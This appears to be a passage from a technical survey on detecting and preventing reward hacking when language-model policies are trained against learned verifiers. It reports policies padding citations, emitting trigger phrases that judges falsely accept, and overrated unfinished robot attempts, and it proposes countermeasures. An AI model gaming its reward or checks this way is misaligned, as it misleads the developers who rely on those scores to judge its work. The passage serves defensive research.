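A verifier that passes an audit can still be exploited during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a process reward model (PRM) that resisted gradient-based attacks before training but was exploited once training began.

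### Comparing the reward with a held-out check

During training, developers should regularly sample new attempts from the current policy and measure the true reward on them. The attempts need to be new because the policy may have stopped making the old ones. The measurement can come from a simulator's success test, a person's judgement or a panel of stronger models, but developers must not train on the results.

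If the success rate is around 70%, it takes about 470 attempts at each of two checkpoints to distinguish a six-percentage-point fall from chance. Running that many attempts is easy in a simulator but would take many hours on a physical robot, so only large falls are practical to detect there.

A single combined score can hide an exploit. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding policy on unseen, real access rules. It got the highest combined score of all the models, 0.779, because citing nearly every feature gave it a recall of 0.965. Its precision was only 0.702, close to the lowest. Developers should therefore track each component of the true reward separately.

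When a panel of judges costs too much to use regularly, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal for when to stop training. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak verifiers' own scores kept rising almost to the end. The signal shows when the policy stops improving under the rubric, so it cannot detect whether the rubric is incomplete.

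### Letting the exact check set the limits

Where an exact check exists, it can limit what the learned score is able to do. Rewriting only successful robot attempts is one way, since an overrated failure then earns no progress reward. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, keep partial credit for failures but confine it to a narrow band. Their method, HERO, rescales the reward model's scores separately for the wrong and right answers in each group:

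wrong answer: −α + 2α · (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

right answer: 1 − β + 2β · (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

With α = β = 0.05, wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a wrong answer always earns less than a right one, however high the reward model rates it. For example, three wrong answers with scores of −2, 1 and 4 would earn −0.05, 0 and 0.05.

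The score applies to the whole answer rather than each step. On four mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.0% with HERO, 58.3% with the exact check alone and 56.4% with the reward model alone. Adding the two rewards in fixed proportions gave between 55.9% and 58.7%, so the band mattered more than having both signals. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times as large raised HERO's average only to 62.8%.

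The team also trained with the reward model alone on problems whose answers are hard to check. The average reward rose from under 5 to over 40, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at update 50 to almost zero by update 150. The paper's reported 55.1% for this kind of training therefore probably comes from an earlier checkpoint.

The band gives less protection when every answer in a group is wrong. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the band's small width, just as it cancels a small weight on the score. Training can therefore still push the policy towards a wrong answer that the verifier overrates.

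Occasional exact rewards protect less against hacking than a limit on every attempt. PURE used exact answers for a tenth of the problems, but this did not prevent hacking in later tests. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, preventing a collapse required a correct checker on every second update, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Stronger and updated verifiers

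If the held-out check finds many false credits, the obvious remedy is a stronger verifier. In the rubric experiments, the strong verifier made about a seventh as many exploitable mistakes as the weak one, but it was substantially more expensive to run. A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed test may also improve training very little. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, which recognizes right answers far better than a common rule-based checker but improved training by only 0.8 points.

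The most useful new training data is the policy's own overrated attempts. In an experiment from the same survey, Li and colleagues found short texts that a judge wrongly accepted and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. The average number of false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and the change prevented all eight collapses. But a new search found other texts that the repaired judge accepted between 9% and 31% of the time, so the search has to continue as training goes on.

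PRIME automatically retrains its verifier on exact results at every update. Without exact results, someone has to supply new labels, and any replay buffer needs rescoring each time the verifier changes.

### Exact checks of single actions

In some tasks, a program can judge each action, so no learned verifier is needed. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use puzzle solvers this way in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, a search finds the shortest solutions from the current position. In Sudoku, the solver has the solution and identifies which cells the player can fill with certainty. In Minesweeper, it uses the visible board to calculate the probability that each square hides a mine.

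An action earns 1 if it matches the solver's choice or if the solver rates it equally good. In Sokoban and Minesweeper, other legal actions earn 0 and illegal ones −1. In Sudoku, a wrong number also earns −1. The policy proposes four actions at each position, and training compares their rewards. Rewards from later steps do not count, so padding an attempt with extra moves earns nothing.

| Puzzles solved | GRPO with success reward | With exact action rewards |
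|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.2% | 28.4% |
| Sudoku | 29.0% | 80.6% |
| Minesweeper | 4.2% | 32.6% |

The gains are large, but they do not come from the rewards alone. During training, the program also carries out one of the best of the four proposed actions, so the policy reaches better positions than it would on its own. Yuan and colleagues did not give the two methods equal total computation or repeat the training with other seeds.

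The rewards are also coarse. In Sokoban, a push that makes the puzzle unsolvable earns 0, the same as a harmless detour. The method's main limit is its need for a reliable solver. A robot's controller can check exactly whether the gripper has closed, but not whether it holds the right bottle securely.

### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward rises while held-out true reward stalls or falls | The policy has found attempts that the verifier overrates | Stop, return to the checkpoint with the best true reward, and add the overrated attempts to the audit |
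| A stronger check rejects a growing share of newly credited work | The verifier is too weak for the current policy | Use a stronger verifier or retrain it on recent attempts |
| Citations, steps or tool calls multiply without better results | The reward does not penalize irrelevant additions | Add a precision term or reward only new progress |
| Nearly every attempt gets the top score | The verifier no longer distinguishes between attempts | Check a sample by hand, then use harder tasks or a finer score |
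| Attempts become empty or begin with the same phrase | A particular text triggers a false acceptance | Let the exact check override the score, and train the verifier to reject the text |
| A robot repeatedly stops just short of the goal with a high score | The verifier accepts unfinished work | Test it on shortened clips and require an exact success check |
| Rubric scores rise, but judges without the rubric prefer the old model | The rubric leaves out part of the task | Change the rubric, since a better verifier will not help |
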